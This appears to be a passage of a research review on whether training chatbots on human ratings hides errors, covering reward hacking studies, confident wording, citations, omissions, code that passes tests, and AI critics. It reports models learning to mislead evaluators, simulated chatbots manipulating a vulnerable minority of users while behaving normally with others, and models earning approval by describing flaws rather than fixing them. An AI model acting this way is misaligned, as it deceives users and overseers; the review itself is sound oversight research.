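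To find out how much the passages mattered, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not show the decline with rising reward that they define as reward hacking. Something other than the missing text had therefore contributed to the original decline. They lacked the computing power to test whether the model or the prompts were responsible, since each run with full passages took about three days on eight expensive chips.

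According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The team argued that popular training software often shortens texts, and that only the richest laboratories can afford to train on long ones. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

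This defence works better for the reward model than for the model in training. People with three minutes cannot read a long passage, so a reward model without the passage is a crude but reasonable imitation of them. But shortening the text for the model in training has nothing to do with the limits of human raters, and it made most of the questions unanswerable. The paper also describes its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and does not mention the cuts. An appendix lists each model's inputs without the passage, but few readers would notice that it is missing.

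### How much of the result survives?

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups and showed that training on ratings can greatly improve accuracy when the passages are available. They did not ask people to judge the results, so they did not measure whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even in their run without the passages, the arguments may have become more persuasive while accuracy stayed the same, which is close to what the original paper reported. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, but exploiting the reward model does not have to make a model less accurate.

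Neither team makes this comparison, but the flawed experiment resembles the restoration of a damaged photograph, where missing information means the result can look realistic without being accurate. The reading task required the model to choose an answer and defend it, so it could not express uncertainty. A model that cannot work out the answer can still make its argument more convincing, and under these conditions a reward for sounding right could improve little else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ratings conceals errors when the model lacks the information and the score cannot check the facts, but poor evidence about questions that the model could have answered.

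Chatbots do face questions they lack the knowledge to answer, such as those about obscure facts they never properly learned. But in the canal example, the more worrying case is the one where the model knows the length and the rater does not. An experimenter could reproduce that case by giving the full passage to the model and none of it to the reward model. The original experiment withheld text from both models, and the critique either restored it to both or withheld it from both. If training followed the ideal RLHF formula, wrong answers in this third version would keep their share among answers that look equally good to the reward model, which is neglect. Running the experiment could show whether real training does worse.

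If training makes a model accurate enough, people could also accept fewer wrong answers even though each error is harder to notice. Suppose that the corrected training had still raised the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. The model was wrong on 51% of questions before training and 28% after, so evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer on about 24% of all questions before training and about 20% after. These figures combine two different experiments, so they only illustrate why a higher false positive rate does not necessarily leave people worse informed.

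### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect across 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks included additions, anagrams, science questions, and geography questions such as which city within 98 kilometres of Altea has the most people. Each task came in 15 wordings. The researchers classed each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant outputs included refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

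Models with extra training to follow instructions gave more correct answers than models trained only to predict text. They also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Avoidance did not reliably increase as the questions got harder, so users could not count on a model to avoid questions it was unable to answer correctly.

In a separate study, people who judged whether outputs were correct often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could tell were hard. Their mistakes were rare only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Most participants were not experts.

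If a raw model is asked how long the Suez Canal is and responds with a list of other canals, the failure is obvious. Many people will not notice the error if its successor answers 139 kilometres. This would be concealment, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it happens because developers have usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain.

However, the study cannot show that ratings caused the change. The extra training took many forms, and the tuned BLOOM models were trained on example tasks without human ratings. The GPT models also grew much larger over the same period. LLaMA 2 allows a cleaner comparison, because its chat versions used RLHF and each has an untuned version of the same size. But the shift from avoidant to incorrect answers was less marked in the LLaMA family than in GPT. The human study also reports people's mistakes by question difficulty, so it does not show whether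 people judged tuned models less accurately than untuned ones.

Some of the avoidance that disappeared was not useful either. Raw models often avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than by admitting ignorance. Zhou and colleagues found that when tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know. This improvement was too small to make up for the overall decline in avoidance.

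These models are all old now. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in models from later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the faults still occurred, but not how often.

### When raters have the source in front of them

Training on ratings can also make a model more truthful. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a small model wrote answers of a few sentences based on Wikipedia passages. Raters compared these answers with the passages and a human-written answer, spending about six minutes on each question. The researchers had chosen 15 raters from about 70 applicants by having them mark up sample answers.

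Ordinary RLHF on these preferences greatly reduced factual errors compared with the base model, but produced more irrelevant and repetitive text. The usual worry is almost the reverse, that style will improve while the facts get worse. The result makes sense if raters with the source at hand notice false statements easily and mind them more than padding. Two raters who checked the same sentence agreed 92% of the time on whether it contained a factual error.

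The result does not rule out hidden errors, because the same group of raters, with the same passages, also judged the trained models. In the final test, they would probably have missed the same kinds of errors they tended to miss during training. The experiment does show that facts can become part of an answer's visible quality if raters can check them, and none of the three claims then applies to those facts.

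Wu and colleagues also tried a more detailed method. Raters marked each irrelevant passage, factual error and omission, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. They then left out one reward at a time, which comes close to a direct test of what happens to a quality that the score ignores:

| Training | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 |
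| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| No reward for relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| No reward for factual accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 |
| No reward for completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 |

The first two columns show the share of the text that the reward models classified as free of errors. Completeness scores have no fixed scale, but higher is better.

Training without a reward for factual accuracy raised the share of sentences with errors from 26.5% to 36%, while relevance improved a great deal. This is the clearest evidence here that training sacrificed accuracy for relevance. Accuracy fell because the reward for relevance favoured short, direct answers, and the model stopped drawing on the passages. For example, when asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, the model answered about $2 billion. The passage gives that figure for the whole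 disaster, including compensation for victims and scrapping the ship.

Relevance also fell well below its starting level when training ignored it, because the model copied large parts of the passages. But completeness improved slightly without its own reward, probably because the reward for factual accuracy encouraged the model to use the passages. So whether an ignored quality gets worse depends on what the other rewards encourage. Economic models of divided effort also predict that an unrewarded quality can improve in this way.

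This experiment only imitates a blind spot, because the raters could see the factual errors and the researchers chose to ignore them. The scores also come from reward models, not people. The reward model for factual accuracy was right about 78% of the time, and a change in writing style could have affected its scores. Still, the training in the fourth row did not reward high scores from that model, so the decline is harder to dismiss as an artifact than an improvement would be.

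### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback has already led commercial products to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than on the ratings of people paid to follow instructions. Paid raters can be given a reference book, a checklist and more time, whereas users who click a thumbs-up have usually just received the answer to a question they could not answer themselves, and may click only because the answer pleased them.

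The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in which such clicks seem to have had too much influence. It only partly fits the idea of hidden errors, because users could see the flattery that they rated highly. Viewers may similarly prefer a picture with too much contrast.

Flattery can hide the mistake it endorses, such as a user's wrong guess about the length of the canal. This is sacrifice if the old version would have corrected the user, because training replaced a correct answer with a pleasing one, but it is closer to neglect if the old version would also have agreed, but less warmly. Neither preference scores nor OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows which happened. To find out, someone would have to present the same mistaken beliefs to both versions and count how often each corrects them.

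Simulations suggest that training on user feedback could produce faults that are harder to spot. In one set of experiments, language models trained on the reactions of simulated users learned to encourage some of them in self-destructive behaviour. Some models also learned to steer users away from actions that would have led to bad feedback, which conceals the failure because the user never reaches the point where it would show. These faults could appear even when a very small minority of users responded well to such treatment, because a model could learn to recognize those users and behave normally with everyone else.

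A developer who reads a random sample of conversations would then find little wrong, and average satisfaction would look healthy. But designers choose how simulated users respond. The experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a minority if it exists, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for misleading them.

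## In which parts of an output do unnoticed errors collect?

A codec's errors collect in predictable places, such as just under a loud note or in fine colour detail. If ratings shape chatbots in a similar way, hidden errors should also collect where raters are least likely to notice them. The history of codecs suggests that these errors might occur beside something impressive, in details that take effort to check, in what the output leaves out, or in patterns that human senses handle badly. Others might become apparent only when someone uses the output.

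A study can show that people miss a kind of error without showing that training on ratings made the error more common. To show that, researchers need to compare the trained model with its base model, and few have done so.

### Confident wording

A confident tone is the closest thing in a chatbot's answer to a loud note. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative. Online workers marked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

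| Tone | Answers with errors, according to the workers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only 57% of the faulty answers when the tone was cautious, 21% when there was no instruction and 9% when the tone was assertive. They also ranked the three tones by error rate in the wrong order. From the cautious to the assertive answers, the error rate they reported fell by two thirds, while the rate the researchers found doubled.

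The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The instructions also affected length. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would reword the same answer in each tone without changing its facts.

Sophisticated language seems to mislead people less than confidence does. Workers marked errors about as often in answers meant to use long words and technical terms (4.4%) as in answers meant to use language suited to a child (5.1%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

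A confident tone also differs somewhat from masking, because a loud note hides noise only at nearby frequencies, whereas tone seems to affect how people judge the whole answer. In another part of the study, workers saw some answers that belonged to a different question. They marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although neither kind of error depends on the question. They probably formed a general impression first, then judged the details to match.

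*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that speakers of several languages trust confident wording too much, although the normal level of confidence varies by language. Hedges made up 59% of the phrases that GPT-4o used to express certainty or doubt in Japanese, while 80% of those in Mandarin were emphatic.

Whether training on ratings makes models more confident is harder to establish. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model could easily learn to score them higher. They also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a model from Cohere whose answers got similar scores. But the two have different base models, and Llama 2 Chat was not always assertive. When it was asked how to make sloe gin, for example, its answer included a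 warning that this might be illegal and gave no recipe.

The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes more direct evidence. Some researchers found that chatbots tend to use emphatic phrases rather than hedges, and that this tendency is weaker in models not trained on human preferences. Others found a bias towards certainty in a reward model. However, the confidence a model states as a number may become more accurate after RLHF. Ratings therefore probably make models sound more certain, but none of these studies measured how many wrong answers the extra certainty hides.

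### Citations

A citation also makes an answer look reliable, whether or not the source supports the text. On the website Search Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 of these votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. In their Bradley-Terry model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer that led by one standard deviation in either kind of citation would therefore win about 57% of the time, all else equal. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that voters penalized them.

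These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other strengths. But a reward model trained on such votes would score relevant citations little higher than irrelevant ones. Irrelevant citations are easier to find, so a model with a limited number of searches could earn a higher reward by citing more sources at the expense of relevance. Miroyan and colleagues did not compare any model with its base model, so they could not test whether this happens.

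Researchers are less easily swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website where researchers compare answers to scientific questions and vote for the better one. They clearly preferred answers whose citations supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although researchers did like a variety of sources.

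In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators who had or were studying for a PhD also penalized answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, an error anyone can see without opening a source.

Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same answers. The models could not open the sources, yet all four gave more weight to variety than the researchers did in the larger set. A developer who replaced the researchers with one of these models would therefore reward a different kind of citation and miss different errors.

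### Errors that take time to check

A chatbot's refusal to answer is obvious at once, but checking a date, reading a source or running a program on an unusual input takes longer. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark specific errors and another group give overall scores. A refusal lowered the overall score more than any other error, while a factual error lowered it much less. Workers also agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

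The factual errors had a small effect on the score, more likely because people missed them than because they noticed them and didn't mind. Even the workers who were looking for factual errors missed most of them. They had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but their pay works out to less than three minutes of work per pair of answers, and in the first experiment they had ten kinds of error to look for.

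Experts also miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written draft replies to patients, some of which contained errors. Doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

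*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely how such errors go unnoticed. Three evaluators, all academics in communication technology, judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Two analysts judged the same answers and then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments.

In the last round, some questions were about things that did not exist. Google's Gemini described the outcomes of a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, and cited real sources about topics the summit might have covered. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the list as a problem.

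The evaluators often mentally corrected an answer as they read it, much as people read past a typo. They filled gaps, reconciled contradictions and accepted guesses as helpful extra detail. They treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. One evaluator called a clear and complete answer too brief, and some answers with poor sources were rated highly credible. The evaluators also confused the criteria, for instance by lowering a score for correctness because an answer lacked depth.

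The study had only three evaluators and mostly qualitative results, so it cannot show how often people do this. It also tested finished chatbots, so it cannot show how much of their plausible style came from ratings. But the results suggest that giving raters more criteria will not help much if they score them all from one general impression.

At least some evidence suggests that training can make errors more common when they take time to check. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong programs after it was trained, because the few simple tests they tried often missed the remaining faults. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, whose raters had the source in front of them, training reduced factual errors. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but both results fit the idea that errors persist where checking takes a lot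 of time.

### Omissions

Someone who asks which ships can use the Suez Canal may get an accurate answer that leaves out the limit on how deep a ship can sit in the water. Everything in the text is correct, so nothing draws the reader's attention to the omission. Listeners can likewise fail to notice that a codec has dropped a tone completely, although they do notice a tone that keeps switching on and off.

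Medical notes written by AI "scribes", which many doctors now use, are a good test because a recording of the consultation shows what the note should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits by people in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The audits show that people can find omissions when that is their job, but they don't show how many a busy doctor would catch.

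Fox and colleagues tested language models as judges of such notes. They paired sound notes with versions containing a single error, then checked whether each judge scored the faulty version lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. The researchers suggest that an open question about what is missing gives the model no text to check.

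*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap outside medicine. The researchers added two wrong entries to answer keys or removed two right ones, then had language models review the keys. Two of the models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest model found 38% of the missing entries, but it also suggested more than five unnecessary additions to each key that was already complete.

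People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite another study with planted errors, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The doctors may still have missed most of both, but the result doesn't support the idea that omissions are especially hard to notice for people who know what should be there. A layperson reading about the canal without that knowledge might do worse.

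The difference matters when developers use language models in place of raters. Training a model to satisfy such a judge would do little to make it include inconvenient details. Recent models do leave things out. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions and were also too long.

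None of this shows that training on ratings adds omissions. In the one relevant comparison with a base model, Wu and colleagues found that answers became slightly more complete after training, even when the training did not reward completeness.

### The end of a long answer

A rater with three minutes may skim the last paragraphs of an answer or never reach them, so we can expect unnoticed errors to collect there. We have no similar reason to expect them at the end of a compressed recording, because the ear recovers from a loud sound within a third of a second.

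*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that long summaries, such as those of 800 words, became markedly less faithful to the original document towards the end. The study measured where the errors were, so it does not show whether people were more likely to miss them.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three reasons why longer answers might be less accurate:

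- An early mistake leads to later ones.
- The model copes less well as the text it has to keep track of grows.
- The model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add details it is less sure of.

If the third reason is right, raters could increase errors simply by rewarding length. Training would then push the model to use its less reliable knowledge, even if it never sacrificed accuracy for another quality. Search Arena's voters favoured longer answers, and the workers in Hosking's study liked length until answers became repetitive. But in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where length was almost the only difference, most people chose the shorter answer. People may like the extra content that usually comes with length, in which case training would favour longer answers only while the extra length added content.

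The end of an answer can also be its most accurate part. In one case from Oliveira and colleagues, a chatbot planned a trip to Japan for mid-May and recommended three cherry blossom festivals. It mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then, so a rater who stopped early would have missed the correction.

### Shadows, reflections and motion

People may be poor at seeing errors in perspective, much as they are poor at seeing fine detail in colour. In a photograph of a building, parallel edges should converge on a single vanishing point, but few people would notice if the edges missed it slightly.

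*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined pictures from DALL·E 2, an early image generator. Shadows and buildings usually looked right in any small area but did not fit together across the whole picture, and reflections were often implausible. The paper notes that human vision is relatively insensitive to inconsistent perspective. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) showed that classifiers given only information about perspective, lines or shadows could reliably identify generated images that had fooled simpler detectors.

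The problem outlasted those early systems. *ControlVP* (2025) shows buildings with several conflicting vanishing points in pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, though all three are now old. Some errors of this kind are easy to see once someone points them out. For example, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for the public, includes an image of a runner whose shadow is a thin strip.

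For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked more than 50,000 website visitors to judge, without such help, whether pictures were real. In the main experiment, visitors recognized generated images 76% of the time. They recognized 72% when they had one second to look and 82% when they had 20 seconds.

The researchers then looked for faults in 218 of the harder images. They found anatomical errors, such as malformed fingers, in 51% and functional errors, such as a guitar with slack strings, in 59%. Yet when visitors explained why they thought a picture was fake, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function, which suggests that people check hands and faces first.

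On average, visitors identified images with anatomical errors as fake 65% of the time and images with functional errors 64% of the time. But their accuracy was close to chance on a third of the images with functional errors, compared with about a fifth of those with anatomical errors. Unlimited viewing time also helped more with functional errors. These rates don't measure how often visitors noticed the particular fault, because they could call an image fake for some other reason. Visitors also called about a quarter of the real photographs fake, so some of their correct answers were luck.

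Only 20 of the harder images broke the laws of physics, too few for a separate detection rate. Visitors mentioned physics in 15% of their comments, so they paid some attention to it, though some may have objected to normal lighting. The experiment ran in 2024 with models such as Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL, and people probably catch fewer images from 2026 models.

One part of the experiment resembles training on ratings. The researchers reviewed more than 3,000 candidate images and kept those that did not look fake at first glance. They later generated 482 new images from some of the same prompts and used them all. The hand-picked images were more convincing than 84% of the new ones, although many still contained faults. Selecting images by eye therefore made them harder to recognize as generated. Unlike training, the selection did not change the image models, and we can't tell whether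 the chosen images had fewer faults or only less visible ones.

Motion in generated video can also be wrong and still look fine. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with film of real physical experiments. Six models, including OpenAI's Sora, showed very limited physical understanding, and how realistic their videos looked was unrelated to how well they followed physics. The benchmark does not measure how many of these errors viewers notice.

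The benchmark's scores also need some caution. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and revised 57.6% of its samples. When they tested six models on both versions, the rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.46). That is equivalent to about four of the fifteen pairs of models switching order.

These errors can be explained without reference to raters. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* suggests that reflections came out badly because they are less common in the model's training images. If raters cannot see such errors, training on their ratings would at most leave the errors uncorrected. Showing that it does more harm than that would require measuring the geometry of a model's images before and after the training.

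### Code that passes its tests

Some faults in code appear late, when another programmer has to change it or a user gives it unexpected data, much as some codec noise becomes noticeable only after later processing.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human review of code that AI agents wrote for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents, which dated from early 2025, often wrote code that worked as intended but that a project could not easily use as it was. METR's reviewers looked for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other faults in code quality. An automatic test of what the program does will miss most of these.

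METR (2026) followed this up with project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four of them reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The share they would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. LeadDev reports a rejection rate of between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

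Some of the reasons concerned quality, such as code that would be hard to maintain. But maintainers also found changes that passed the tests yet broke other parts of the program or failed at their main task. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, automatic tests caught wrong results on unusual inputs that the student evaluators had missed. METR's maintainers, by contrast, caught clumsy or damaging code that the tests had missed. Training a model only on tests instead of quick human approval should therefore leave fewer errors on unusual inputs but more code that is hard to maintain.

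METR tested finished models, so its results don't show what their training added. Its reviewers also judged the code before anyone relied on it. A maintainer who rejects a change expects trouble later but may be wrong. Some accepted changes may also have failed later.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Where hidden errors should collect | Main evidence | That people or tests miss them | That training on ratings adds them |
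|---|---|---|---|
| Under confident wording | Workers reported errors in 2.2% of assertive answers; Hosking and colleagues found them in 24.6% | Moderate; small expert sample | Weak; training may add confidence, but nobody counted the errors it hides |
| Behind citations | Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones in votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed | Moderate for the public, weak for researchers | None |
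| In details that take time to check | Doctors missed two thirds of faulty drafts; evaluators passed more wrong programs after training | Strong | Moderate; one experiment with small, old models |
| In omissions | AI judges did little better than guessing in tests by Fox and colleagues; doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors | Strong for AI judges, weak for people | None; one small result points the other way |
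| Near the end of long answers | Long summaries became less faithful towards the end | None | None |
| In image geometry and video physics | Software finds errors in perspective and motion in realistic-looking output | Weak; no separate detection rates | None |
| In code that fails in later use | Maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed tests in METR's study | Strong for tests; nobody followed the code into use | None |

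## What brings hidden errors to light?

People found the codec faults and wrong answers described so far because they had something the original judges lacked, such as a hint about what to listen for, a complete scan or an answer key. Most remedies for hidden errors in chatbots also add something to the judging, while others keep the same ratings and change how the model learns from them.

A remedy may remove hidden errors or only move the threshold at which raters notice them. If raters had an encyclopedia, for example, training would make a model less likely to misstate the length of the Suez Canal, but errors on topics the encyclopedia doesn't cover would be as hard to notice as before.

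### A floor under the error rate

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, offers a theorem about the limits of learning from people. Each question has a true answer, and raters produce a signal that may leave out part of the truth. He makes three main assumptions:

1. Everything the model learns about the true answers comes through the raters.
2. Training succeeds, so the model ends up as good as it can be by the raters' standard.
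3. Even the most accurate of the models that are best by the raters' standard falls short of the best possible accuracy, by an amount γ greater than zero.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the model's error stays at least γ above the lowest possible error, however large the model or the set of ratings. This is unsurprising, because the third assumption already includes this minimum gap.

In another of his versions, a floor might come from questions on which raters would respond the same way whichever of two answers were true. Ratings can't reveal which one is true, so if the first is true with probability *p*, the model's chance of being wrong is at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. In the earlier example, where 193 kilometres had a 60% chance of being right, that minimum is 40%.

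A further version, about RLHF, is false as stated, because true quality does not always suffer when the raters' bias differs from one model to another. Raters who exaggerated every real difference in quality by the same factor would have such a bias, but they would still choose the best model.

For a language model, the first assumption is the hardest to accept, because the model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone rates its answers. Even if ratings cannot teach it the canal's length, it may have already learned the length from an encyclopedia that the rater never opened. Rodriguez Dominguez counts human-written text as part of human supervision. With that definition, the assumption can stand, but the floor then depends on what people have not written down rather than on what a rater can check in three minutes.

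According to the theory, adding a signal such as the result of running a program lowers the floor if the signal carries information about the truth that the ratings lack. If the signal completely determines the truth, the floor disappears.

The experiments add little support. In one, a scoring program had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. A reward model alone picked it 69.6% of the time, and giving equal weight to a second signal raised this to 98.3%, but that signal was the answer key. On real preference data, the second signal came from a small language model. It raised accuracy from 39.9–44.1% to 44.0–46.5%, depending on the reward model, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. If every prediction had been reversed, accuracy would have been above 50%, and the second signal would have lowered it.

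### Practice, time and votes

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models, and compared their verdicts with careful reference judgments. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice, they were right 82.7% of the time, though some of the difference may reflect which workers returned.

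A majority vote among five or six workers raised the first figure to 80.6%. Voting removes mistakes that different people make on different sentences, but not mistakes that most of them share.

Extra time doesn't help much when raters lack the knowledge to use it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up. They still missed many bugs that other programmers had planted, partly because they made few comments and partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

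### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that points out possible faults in an answer for a rater to consider. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained early critics at OpenAI, mainly on summaries. In an example from their data, a summary sets a king's story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the setting is a video game. People who had a critic's help found about 50% more flaws. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

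Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but were also better at criticizing their own answers. Their critiques still seemed to leave out some relevant information the models had. The study found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect that an answer was flawed.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic called CriticGPT, mostly on code with planted bugs. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, and the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the faulty code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF. The bugs had to be known in advance so that the critic could be rewarded for finding them.

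CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers. People preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These results show that some of ChatGPT's training data rewarded errors that a rater had missed. They don't show how much CriticGPT improved the detection rate, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had identified a problem.

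### False alarms

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than human reviewers did. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more false ones. People who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments. Their reviews had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own but more than those of people working alone.

Critics have improved since then, but they still raise false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Between 82% and 86% of the criticisms from three AI models were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had made, and most of these were also correct.

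Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human reviewers did. A panel of three AI critics therefore probably shares more blind spots than a panel of three people.

False alarms may do less damage in training than these figures suggest. In the earlier worked example, the base model gives 70 correct answers and 10 hidden errors that look equally good. Suppose a critic flags half of the hidden errors and a tenth of the correct answers, and raters reject everything it flags. Seven of its 12 flags are false alarms, but 63 correct answers and 5 hidden errors remain, so ideal training would cut the share of hidden errors among answers that look right from 12.5% to 7.4%. A critic helps as long as it flags a larger share of the hidden errors than of the correct answers.

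This assumes that the false alarms are random. If a critic always objected to the same unusual but correct method, training would teach the model to avoid that method. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into ratings in this way.

The hidden errors that survive will be the ones the critic tends to miss. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 1,858 pairs of research plans. One plan in each pair described an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a planted flaw that typically changed only 2% of the text. Anthropic's Opus 5 picked the sounder plan in 77.9% of pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the sounder plan in both orders, so guessing would have scored 25%. The remaining 22.1% is not a miss rate for ordinary work, because the test left out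 the easiest pairs and a human check suggested that about 14% of the pairs were not valid.

The reasons the models gave for choosing the flawed plans are more worrying than the score. The models tended to choose a flawed plan when it looked more specific, more open about its methods or more conventional. In one case, a model identified that a plan leaked information it should have withheld, then chose that plan because the plan disclosed the leak. An AI trained against such a critic could earn approval by describing its flaws in detail without fixing them.

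### Evidence without a verdict

A critic's mistakes also matter more if raters adopt its verdicts. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, far more than the human workers did. But people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Leaving those to a majority vote of people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

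The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people who were judging the difficult sentences. Three conditions show the tradeoff:

| What the rater saw | Rater's accuracy when the AI was right | Rater's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

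Seeing a verdict and the reasoning behind it helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With quotations, people and the fact-checker together reached 91.3% accuracy. Once people had more practice, though, quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it.

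Asking a chatbot for sources should similarly expose hidden errors if raters read the sources. The fact-checker quoted web pages word for word, and raters could see the quotations beside the claim. But voters on Search Arena seemed to reward even irrelevant citations.

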